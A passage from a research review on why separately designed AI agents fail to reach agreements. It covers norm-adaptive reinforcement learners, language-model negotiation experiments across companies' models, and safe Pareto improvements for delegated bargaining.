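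The results for LOLA in this game are less informative because nearly all its agents behaved in an egalitarian way. Stastny and colleagues labelled the agents slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian. The two groups hardly differed, so it is unsurprising that the researchers found little additional failure between them. They also discarded runs in which neither agent became competent at collecting coins. The evidence that different rules cause failure in this game therefore comes mainly from the tit-for-tat agents.

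### When disagreement looks like defection

The tit-for-tat agents failed for different reasons in the two bargaining games. In the concert game, Bea's agent expects Stan's agent to come to Bach, where Stan's agent would get 1. Stan's agent instead goes to Stravinsky alone and gets 0. Because it loses 1 by departing from the cooperative move, Bea's agent doesn't count this as defection. Stastny and colleagues think that an agent should treat disagreement differently from defection. But Bea's agent has no way to respond to disagreement, so it keeps going to Bach alone.

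In the asymmetric Coin Game, an inequality-averse co-player gets a reward for taking a Disagreement coin. A utilitarian agent treats this as defection and punishes the co-player, even though the co-player is following an impartial rule. The agent can punish by waiting, so that nobody collects anything.

Separately trained agents can behave perfectly in training. Two utilitarian agents never give each other a reason to punish, so their designer doesn't see how they would react to a co-player with another idea of fairness. For a simplified class of games, Stastny and colleagues prove that some policies are optimal under their own welfare functions but end up punishing each other permanently. In the concert game, Bea's agent can hold Stan's to at most 1 by always going to Bach, and Stan's can hold hers to at most 2 by always going to Stravinsky. An agent that does this as punishment looks exactly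 like one insisting on its own concert. If both do it at once, both get 0.

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes a related mistake in learning methods that encourage equal rewards. Agents with unequal roles can cooperate equally well and still get different rewards. These methods may treat the difference as unfair and penalize agents that are cooperating fully. An agent with a lower reward may also defect to close the gap. The paper proposes comparing each agent's reward with the range possible for that agent before comparing agents.

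One such correction is to halve Bea's payoffs, which makes the concert game symmetric. An egalitarian agent that applied it would choose the fair coin, while one that compared the original payoffs would still go to Stravinsky. The correction removes one cause of mistaken punishment, but two designers also have to agree on whether to apply it.

### Agents that can change their norms

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of policies that comply with it, a rule for judging whether somebody has departed from them, and policies for punishing departures. In the concert game, one possible norm is that both players always go to Bach and punish a departure by continuing to go there. There is a matching norm for Stravinsky.

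A norm-adaptive policy can follow more than one norm, depending on what the agent has observed so far. To build one, Stastny and colleagues gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, either at random or by an order of preference, and follows the cooperative policy for it.
2. If it detects that its co-player is following a different welfare function, it picks again from its set.
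3. If the co-player is defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

It checks for disagreement before it checks for defection, so that it doesn't punish a co-player for having another idea of fairness.

Suppose Bea's agent accepts only the utilitarian rule, while Stan's accepts both rules and picks at random. Half the time, Stan's agent starts with the inequality-averse rule and goes to Stravinsky. If it notices the disagreement at once and picks again after each mismatch, the two agents miss each other once on average before settling on Bach. If both agents accept both rules and pick this way, they also miss each other once on average, but are equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky. The random choice matters because two agents that both switched concerts after every mismatch would keep missing each other.

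In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions did not overlap. The table gives the normalized scores of separately trained agents in the asymmetric Coin Game.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts: utilitarian | Second player accepts: inequality-averse | Second player accepts: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
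| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if only the second player is adaptive, and to 0.91 if only the first is. The improvement may be smaller when only the second player is adaptive because the utilitarian first player can still mistake its co-player's early moves for defection and punish them.

An agent's set of welfare functions determines which agreements it will accept, as an acceptance threshold does. These agents have no explicit beliefs about each other's sets, but they find any overlap by trying one welfare function after another. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with a large set should first try the functions its co-player is most likely to follow. That would require beliefs about which agreements the co-player would accept, and the experiment did not test agents with such beliefs.

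### The cost of flexibility

A flexible agent cooperates with more kinds of co-player, but a stubborn co-player can exploit it. The draft shows this with a protocol for the concert game. Before playing, each agent announces the fairness rules it accepts. If they have any rules in common, they follow one of those, chosen at random. Otherwise, Bea's agent follows the utilitarian rule and Stan's follows the inequality-averse one. Bea's payoff is listed first.

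| Bea's agent accepts | Stan's agent accepts: utilitarian | Stan's agent accepts: inequality-averse | Stan's agent accepts: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Inequality-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents accept both rules, Bea gets 3 and Stan gets 1.5. But if Bea expects Stan's agent to accept both, she can raise her payoff to 4 by using an agent that accepts only the utilitarian rule. Stan can likewise raise his to 2 by using an agent that accepts only the inequality-averse rule. If both do this, they get nothing.

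The principals are now playing Chicken. Suppose each principal chooses between an agent that accepts both rules and a stubborn one that insists on the rule that favours its principal. In one equilibrium, each principal chooses the stubborn agent with probability one third, so one time in nine both agents are stubborn and reach no agreement. This happens even though the principals know all the payoffs and choose rationally.

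In a pure coordination game, by contrast, a driver loses nothing by announcing that either side of the road will do.

The appendix of the published study gives a more general argument about policies that are in equilibrium with partners of their own kind. Suppose Bea's utilitarian agent has a policy that forms an equilibrium with a utilitarian partner at Bach, where the partner gets 1. No other policy in Stan's place can then get more than 1 against it, since otherwise the partner would gain by switching. Similarly, if Stan's egalitarian agent has a policy that forms an equilibrium with an egalitarian partner at Stravinsky, Bea's agent can't get more than 2 against it. When the two agents meet, each therefore gets at most what it would have got by always accepting the other's preferred outcome.

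The agents can do better together, for example by taking turns and averaging 3 and 1.5, only if at least one has a policy that isn't in equilibrium with other agents of its kind. If Bea's agent is willing to take turns with an egalitarian partner, a partner who would have accepted Bach now gains by acting egalitarian. This trade-off would remain even if the agents could communicate.

An agent can also be partly flexible, accepting both rules but favouring one. Suppose Bea's agent picks the utilitarian rule 90 per cent of the time, while Stan's picks each rule half the time. Nine in ten of their agreements are then on Bach, and the average payoffs are about 3.8 for Bea and 1.1 for Stan. If Stan's agent also picks its favourite rule 90 per cent of the time, the agents miss between four and five concerts on average before they agree. If both do so 99 per cent of the time, they miss about 50.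 Two principals who each try to gain a little more can therefore bring back most of the original problem, even though both agents are adaptive and accept the same rules.

### What the agents already knew

Stastny and colleagues assume that both agents have the same correct model of the game, including each other's rewards. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, because principals may use different simulators and have reasons to misstate what they want. For example, Stan could get a utilitarian agent to agree to Stravinsky by exaggerating how much he values it.

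They also assume that the principals are reasonable, meaning they would accept a fair coin flip in a symmetric game. The adaptive agents use a fixed procedure to switch between welfare functions on a finite list that the designers wrote. The list had only two functions in the main experiments. With a long list, two agents might spend many rounds looking for a function they share, and two companies with different lists might have none in common. Even two agents that both want the highest total payoff could choose different agreements because they have different beliefs about the consequences.

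### Learning which rule to use

In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) had agents learn from experience which rule to follow. They observe that many opponent-shaping methods, including LOLA, approximate a Stackelberg strategy, which assumes that the co-player will see the agent's policy and respond in the way that is best for the co-player. In Chicken, an agent that assumes this drives straight, expecting the other driver to swerve, so two such agents crash.

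To avoid this, an agent can maximize a welfare function instead of its own reward, while still assuming that its co-player will respond selfishly. The best welfare function depends on the game. In Chicken, an egalitarian rule leads both agents to an equilibrium in which they randomize, which is better for both than crashing for certain. In Bach or Stravinsky, the egalitarian rule fails because the less satisfied player gets the same reward at either concert. A rule that minimizes the gap between the players' rewards leads them to choose independently at random, so they often end up at different concerts. In another game, the egalitarian rule did better than both selfishness and the gap rule. Levi and colleagues know of no single welfare function that works well in every game.

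With Welfare Function Search, an agent learns which of a few welfare functions to use. It tries different functions over many episodes and gradually favours those that have given it the highest individual reward. The players' strategies reset after each episode, but the agent keeps what it has learned about the functions. In Chicken, an agent that combined this method with a version of LOLA learned to be selfish against a naive learner, and got as much reward as the LOLA agent would have. When two such agents played each other, both learned to reject the selfish function in favour of a mixture of the egalitarian and gap rules, and neither crashed. These results cover five random seeds.

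Here the agents moved away from selfishness because doing so served their own interests. Levi and colleagues also describe a game in which selfishness is the worst choice whatever rule the co-player uses. Against a selfish co-player, a selfish agent gets −30 and an egalitarian one −11.24. Against an egalitarian co-player, the selfish agent gets −6.24 and the egalitarian one 0. In the concert protocol, no choice is worst against every co-player, because the stubborn agent does best against a flexible one.

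The method uses the same hand-written list as Stastny and colleagues' adaptive agents. It also needs many episodes with the same co-player, which two companies' agents would not have if they met once to negotiate a contract. And it encourages fairness only towards co-players that can reduce the reward for selfishness, which the naive learner could not do.

### Agents that can argue about principles

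Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents that can discuss which principles to use, for example by arguing about whether the choice between two outcomes should depend on a third. Their own agents could signal a preference only through their choice of concert or coin, whereas language-model agents can state a rule and defend it.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) provides a richer setting for agents that follow different rules of fairness. It adapts the board game Diplomacy to reward players for welfare as well as conquest. The paper proves that a small version of the game has the structure of a bargaining problem. Two players border the same neutral province, and everyone would benefit from disarming after the first turn, but only one of the two can have the province. There is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium for each way of assigning it, and the two players prefer different equilibria.

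*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes a more direct test of fairness rules. Two language-model agents negotiate how a hospital emergency department should divide scarce resources among patients with different needs and chances of survival. In each round, each agent proposes an allocation and gives a moral justification. The experimenters align one agent with each of several ethical frameworks in turn and leave the other unchanged, so they can attribute differences between negotiations to the first agent's framework. No allocation is best under every framework.

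## Do today's language-model agents fail to agree?

Stastny and colleagues' tit-for-tat agents went to different concerts for 100 rounds partly because they had no way to propose a compromise. Language-model agents can make an offer and, if it is refused, make another. Experiments in which such models bargain over money mostly don't show the impasses we would expect if separately built agents often failed to agree. In the studies below, the models nearly always made a deal, though often a poor or lopsided one.

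### Most negotiations end in a deal

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everybody, but each player had a private value for each of the other colours, from $0.10 to $1.00. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both gain when the first gives the second a blue chip for a green one. Each player proposed three trades, which the other two could accept or refuse.

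Qian and colleagues ran 144 games with 216 people, then replayed the same games with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents or Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agent, a program written for this game, kept probabilities for the other players' values, updated them after every response and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. The study compared each group's total gain with the most that an all-knowing planner could have achieved without making anybody worse off.

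The Bayesian agents got 74 to 80 per cent of this maximum, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o got between 54 and 69 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got between 42 and 45. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and copies of the same model usually accepted. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, and other people refused these offers more often. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and they still earned the most even though their co-players refused many of these proposals.

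A refusal in this game uses up a turn, but the players can still trade later, so it is a much milder failure than a lost contract. The Bayesian agents assumed that a co-player would accept any trade that left it slightly better off. This was true because they met only copies of themselves, an advantage they wouldn't have among strangers. People often turn down lopsided offers, so the Bayesian agents might do worse with them, but no group mixed people and programs. The experiment also doesn't show how much the generous language models would earn against a player who noticed their generosity.

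In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on AgenticPay, 160 tasks about online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B. Each model played both buyer and seller. The agents had up to 20 rounds to propose identical contracts, and ran out of rounds in only 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of tasks, depending on the model.

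On average, the models' contracts captured between 57 and 67 per cent of the possible gain. A higher price only moves money from one side to the other, so the total gain depends on the other terms. If an extra month on a lease is worth $30 to the landlord and costs the tenant $10, adding it creates $20 that they can share through the rent. The models missed many exchanges like this, perhaps partly because their instructions required each agent to keep its priorities confidential.

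Liu and colleagues counted a deal as both fair and efficient if it came close to the maximum gain and the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.2. This standard is loose, since a deal that achieves the full gain can be split as unevenly as 72 to 28 and still pass. Yet no model met it in more than 8.9 per cent of its agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum gain most often, in 21.2 per cent of its agreements, but many of those were lopsided.

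Before each message, the agents in this study wrote down an estimate of the other side's limit, a guess about its tactics and a plan. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from the Qwen3-VL-32B agent, its overall score out of 100 fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in tasks with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. So it seems to help an agent to think about what the other side will accept. But the score combines deal quality, speed and failures, and the comparison covers only one model.

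Researchers can also mistake a deal for an impasse. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 free-form negotiations with each of two models. One model first appeared considerably worse because the software that parsed the conversations had missed some agreements. After the correction, the success rates were about 97 and 93 per cent, or one and two failures in 30. Both models always succeeded when they had to follow a structured protocol. A third task, in which three agents had to agree on a fair allocation, succeeded in only 4.2 per cent of trials, but Albayaydh and Zhao say it produced no usable results.

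### Pairing models from different companies

Most of the negotiations so far were between copies of one model, which share the same habits. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, also paired models from different developers. In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate the order size and the total price. Each unit costs the seller $30 and sells in shops for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. At the best order size, the deal is worth about $2,160 to the pair if demand is high and about $960 if it is low.

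The agents exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they didn't agree. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first negotiated with copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all, and agreed 98.9 per cent of the time. Then the three companies' flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, negotiated with one another 1,440 times and agreed every time.

The table shows the buyer's average percentage share of the gain. The cells that pair a model with itself come from self-play. Some of the others are calculated from the sellers' shares that Liang and Xu report.

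| | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: Gemini-3-Pro | Seller: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer: GPT-5.2** | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| **Buyer: Gemini-3-Pro** | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| **Buyer: Qwen3-Max** | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

A company that tested Gemini-3-Pro only against itself would expect a nearly even split, but Gemini-3-Pro got 79 per cent when it bought from Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max got 91.4 per cent as a buyer in self-play because it is both the toughest buyer and the softest seller of the three models. It got more from each seller than the other two buyers did, and kept less from each buyer than the other two sellers did. Self-play combines these opposite tendencies in one number, so the company can't tell them apart.

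Qwen3-Max does better as a buyer than Gemini-3-Pro whenever they face the same seller, although Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings. As a buyer against other companies' models, Gemini-3-Pro averaged 66.7 per cent and Qwen3-Max about 60. But Gemini-3-Pro's average includes its easy negotiations with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Qwen3-Max's average leaves out that seller because it could face it only in self-play.

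The models therefore had quite different ideas of a good deal but always reached an agreement. The game made this easier in several ways. Everyone knew a profitable deal existed, since each unit sells for twice what it costs, so the buyer's private information didn't have to prevent agreement as it does in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. The agents had instructions to reject only contracts that would lose money. An agent that asked for too much could lower its demand in the next round.

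All nine models also departed from the equilibrium towards more even shares. The prompts told both agents how much each of them lost from a round of delay. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, buyers got 40 per cent in self-play, compared with about 13 per cent in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, buyers got 71 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in equilibrium. Two agents that both lean towards the middle are less likely to make incompatible demands.

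Some of the agreements were mistakes. The study included one older, cheaper model from each company, and 19.2 per cent of these models' negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although the models had been told to reject such contracts. The rate was 36.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.6 per cent for the mid-range models and zero for the flagship models in self-play. The weakest models' high rate of agreement is therefore partly due to their failure to reject bad contracts.

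Stronger models bargained harder. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out for an extra 0.43 rounds on average. Hammond and colleagues warn that mixed-motive failures may get worse as systems become more capable, and a greater willingness to hold out is one way that could happen. But all 480 negotiations between these two models ended in agreement.

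### When talks do break down

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found more frequent failures in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own range of permitted values and a private set of priorities, and walking away was worth only as much to it as the worst contract it was allowed to accept. The two ranges overlapped on every term, so nearly any contract within both ranges was better for both agents than no deal. Even so, 5 to 22 per cent of negotiations failed, depending on the condition.

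The main experiment varied whether an agent received a ranked summary of what the other side cared about, with 100 negotiations in each condition. The results below are averages over the completed deals, on a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
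| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

When only the seller had the extra information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The sellers' written reasoning suggests that they considered this information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its reasoning, and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. The sellers then tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for much in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior finish didn't get a noticeably higher price for it. The final price depended much more on the first price either agent mentioned than on how much the agents cared about price.

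Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making each agent write down, before every offer, what it would concede and what it wanted in exchange. This didn't make the contracts more efficient, and when both agents knew each other's priorities, the failure rate rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

These failure rates are imprecise. With no extra information, the agents failed to agree 13 times out of 100 in one experiment and 5 times in the other, so the jump to 22 per cent when only the seller was informed might be partly chance. The evidence that the information failed to help the seller is stronger. Cosentino and colleagues also repeated their experiments with a second model, DeepSeek-R1.

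These agents had good beliefs about what their co-players wanted but did no better as a result, which is a problem for any simple claim that cooperation depends on beliefs. However, the summary gave no acceptance threshold, and knowing that a buyer cares about the warranty doesn't tell an agent the worst deal the buyer would take. In AgenticPay, agents did estimate the other side's limit, and this seemed to help, although the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

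### Matching choices without talking

Agents can't haggle if they can only choose an action. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports 50-round games played in every pairing of four open models from 2024: Llama-3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion and 72 billion.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other when they answered without reasoning first. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected. Whenever a larger model played it, the larger model started defecting too, and the pair ended up close to permanent mutual defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this contagion, but the results show that the larger models retaliated, as tit-for-tat would. Because every game had only two players, the results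 don't show that a model that had met a defector would then defect against another player.

Whether a model counted as a "cooperator" or a "defector" also depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers renamed the two actions "Circle" and "Square" and described the game neutrally, keeping the same payoff structure, the larger models' cooperation rate fell from 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 2 to 72 per cent. Two companies that use the same model but describe the same situation to it in different words might therefore get agents that behave quite differently.

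The Battle of the Sexes is closer to the question of this report because the players prefer different equilibria. Player A prefers the opera and player B prefers football, and both models could see this in their prompts. In eleven of the twelve pairings of different models, the two players mostly or always met at the opera when they answered directly, whichever model was player A. Player B seems to have been willing to give way.

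Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out a second explanation. The opera was listed first, and models may tend to pick the first option. One game can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the models were choosing the first option, they coordinated only because both prompts listed the options in the same order. If two companies each listed their own favourite first, their agents could then fail to match in every round, though Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't test this.

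Reasoning made this coordination less reliable. When the models reasoned step by step, player B began to push for football. Three of the four models then moved away from a clean equilibrium when they played copies of themselves, while Qwen2.5-32B, which had coordinated worst without reasoning, did better. This fits the suspicion that the easy agreement came from habit, since some of it disappeared when the models thought about their own payoffs. These results cover only four models from 2024, so they don't show how strong the effect is in later systems that always reason before acting.

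### Sharing a cost in a group

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust to their situation. Six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

If the six players split the 120 units equally, each pays 20, or 2 per round, and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. So a group that cares only about its average payoff should pay nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 when it is above. But the 120 can be divided in many ways. When p is 0.9, it is also an equilibrium for one player to pay nothing while the other five pay 24 each. Each player would like to be the one who pays nothing, so the six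 face a bargaining problem.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with one model from each of five developers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When copies of one model played together, four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

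In some games, the prompt also told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows average payments per player, out of 40.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
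| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the goal stated, most of the models stopped paying when there was no risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. A very cautious player might pay 20 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain paying when there is no risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy earned more, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer for each risk level, but this hardly changed what they paid. As with the informed car sellers, a model could give the right answer without acting on it.

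The models' fixed habit of contributing an equal share solved the bargaining problem when every agent in the group was the same model, but it failed in some mixed groups. Six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B typically contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, when the pool was one round's contributions short of the target. The earlier rounds gave the other five no reason to expect this, and the game was over by the time they could see it. They could have learned to expect it only by playing the same partner again.

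Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 tended to pay more than they needed to, so they could absorb the shortfall. Coordinating on the exact amount is more efficient when an agent plays with copies of itself, but it is riskier with unfamiliar agents.

Huynh and colleagues also used the measured payoffs to simulate agents copying more successful ones, much as companies might replace their agents with a model that earns more. When the whole population was a single group of six, this process favoured Qwen3-235B, because a player who contributes less than the rest of the group always earns more than the others' average. With a 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games under this selection, compared with 76 per cent if models were picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, the process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. At least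 in this simulation of one game, the agents that replace today's could be better or worse co-players depending on which agents their owners compare them with.

The study has only ten games in each condition. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some wasteful payments may have been arithmetic errors. All six players started with the same amount, which makes an equal split an obvious answer. If some players were richer, or had more to lose, the models would have had to choose among several defensible ways to share the cost.

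### What the tests leave out

None of these models updated its parameters between games. They could react to earlier events in the same game, but an agent that conceded too much in one game would do the same in the next. Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments with ShapeLLM suggest that learning between games matters, because a small model that kept learning fell into a pattern that its co-player could exploit. Kang's agents did adapt within a long game, but their prompt already described the plan to cooperate on.

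No one ran the test that would match Hammond and colleagues' example, which is to train a negotiator against a narrow set of soft co-players and then introduce tougher ones. The models tested were general-purpose and were given a description of the game. Qian and colleagues suggest that the models' readiness to concede may come from developers training assistants to be agreeable. An agent trained specifically to win negotiations might not concede as readily.

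The stakes in these papers were low or imaginary. Qian and colleagues paid their human participants about $12 each, and the models played for points or pretend money. The closest thing to a real market was Anthropic's Project Deal, which Liang and Xu mention. In it, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings without a person approving each step, and the more capable agents got better prices. But the stakes are much higher in a merger or a ceasefire, where a small chance of failure could matter more than the average result.

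In most of the bargaining studies, failing to agree was also the worst outcome for an agent, apart from a deal that lost money. Liang and Xu deliberately gave neither side an alternative to a deal. Companies usually have another supplier to call, and an agent with a good alternative should refuse more often. Not all of those refusals would be mistakes, so real impasses would be harder to count.

The experiments probably differ most from real use in the instructions agents receive. Researchers gave every agent in a given role much the same prompt, so that differences in the results would come from the models, but real agents will work for people who want different things. According to Qian and colleagues, Imas and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment that results varied more when agents bargained using prompts written by different people than when people bargained directly. Liang and Xu also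 cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, in which the prompt writers' strategies had a large influence.

In Liang and Xu's results, the patience stated in the prompts influenced the division of the gain more than the strength of the model, the buyer's demand or who made the first offer. A company could use this by telling its agent to act as if it were in no hurry, whatever delay really costs the company. This gets the company a larger share if the other side doesn't do the same, but two companies that both do it could bargain for a long time without reaching a deal.

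Giving both sides fixed minimums, like the two binding letters in Schelling's example, would be a harsher test. A model told to accept no less than 60 per cent of the gain has to refuse 59 per cent, even if it would otherwise have compromised.

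## What can be settled before the agents meet?

A company that tells its agent to refuse any share below 60 per cent settles part of the negotiation in advance and makes an impasse more likely. Companies can also act before the agents meet to make an impasse less likely or less harmful.

### A shared rule for dividing gains

The simplest arrangement is for companies to agree on one fairness rule and train all their agents on it. Stastny and colleagues call this the best case. Their separately trained tit-for-tat agents nearly always chose the same concert when they shared a rule, and never did when their rules differed.

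But companies have a reason to disagree about the rule. A company that expects its agent to be in Bea's position gets 4 per concert under the utilitarian rule and 2 under the egalitarian one, so choosing a rule is itself a bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues compare it to the disputes about fairness that make climate agreements difficult.

This second bargaining problem can be easier than the first, because a standard covers many deals and a company may not know which side it will be on. Suppose a company's agent is in Bea's position half the time and in Stan's the other half. Always going to Bach gives the company an average of 2.5, a fair coin gives it 2.25, and always going to Stravinsky gives it 2. Two such companies would both prefer the utilitarian rule, although one of them would object to it in any single deal. They would still agree if each expected to be in Bea's position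 more than a third of the time. A company that only sells has no such reason to compromise. In the motorcycle experiment, far fewer pairs failed to settle when people learned their side only after reading the case, which supports the general idea that agreement is easier before people know their side.

Companies can also accept more than one rule. The norm-adaptive agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiment needed only one acceptable rule in common. Suppose Bea's company accepts any arrangement under which the friends go to Bach at least half the time, and Stan's accepts any under which they go at most 60 per cent of the time. The companies' favourite arrangements are as far apart as possible, but both accept anything between 50 and 60 per cent. Within that range, the choice changes Bea's payoff by at most 0.2 and Stan's by at most 0.1, compared with 2 and 1 for the choice of concert. The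 companies could therefore pick a point in the range at random and lose very little.

The companies could also standardize how their agents handle disagreements. Stastny and colleagues define "higher-order norms", whose followers can switch between norms. Such a norm could include the rule "After a missed concert, pick again at random from your list". Two companies might still choose different procedures, and a stubborn agent could still exploit a flexible one. The evidence for shared rules comes from small reinforcement learners that had the correct payoffs, whereas real companies could exaggerate theirs.

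### Making a clash cheaper

Companies that can't agree on who should give way may still agree to make the clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers principals who trust their agents to play well but can't predict what they will do. The principals jointly tell the agents to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the principals do. These instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if, however the agents would have played, every principal ends up at least as well off as without the instructions, and someone can end up better off.

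*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken in which Player 2 has a third option, to concede.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never concedes, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, 8, which the players can share if they can pay each other.

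Before the game, the principals sign a binding agreement. Each agent will write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and they will reveal the slips at the same time. The slips have no effect by themselves, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game. The agreement assigns a real action to each pair of slips.

| Slips (player 1, player 2) | What the players then do | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
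|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | Clash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The winner still gets 5, the loser gets 3 instead of 1, and a clash does much less harm. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The differences between payoffs stay in the same proportion, so an agent that would have dared in the original game has just as much reason to write "dare".

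Softening only the clash would be a mistake. Suppose the principals raise its payoff from −9 to −2 and change nothing else. In the equilibrium where both agents randomize, each would then dare with probability 2/5 instead of 1/6. They would clash in 16 per cent of games instead of 3 per cent, and their average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2. In the token game, each still dares with probability 1/6, and the average rises to 3.83.

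The principals can accept the token game without agreeing about who would have won. If each is sure that the other's agent will swerve, each expects 5 and will refuse to toss a coin for the win, which is worth only 3 on average. The token game leaves them no worse off if they are right and helps them if they are wrong. Unlike most remedies for impasse, it doesn't require anyone to have accurate beliefs about what the others will accept.

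### What the method assumes

The principals must be able to enforce the agreement, including the part that sometimes calls for a real clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper on token games, deals with commitments that people can verify afterwards. The example above also requires payments between the players.

The approach assumes that the agents never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for language models. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the actions in a prisoner's dilemma and described it neutrally, the models' cooperation rates changed by tens of percentage points. Principals could keep the wording of the token game close to that of the original, but none of these papers tests whether language models would then play both games alike.

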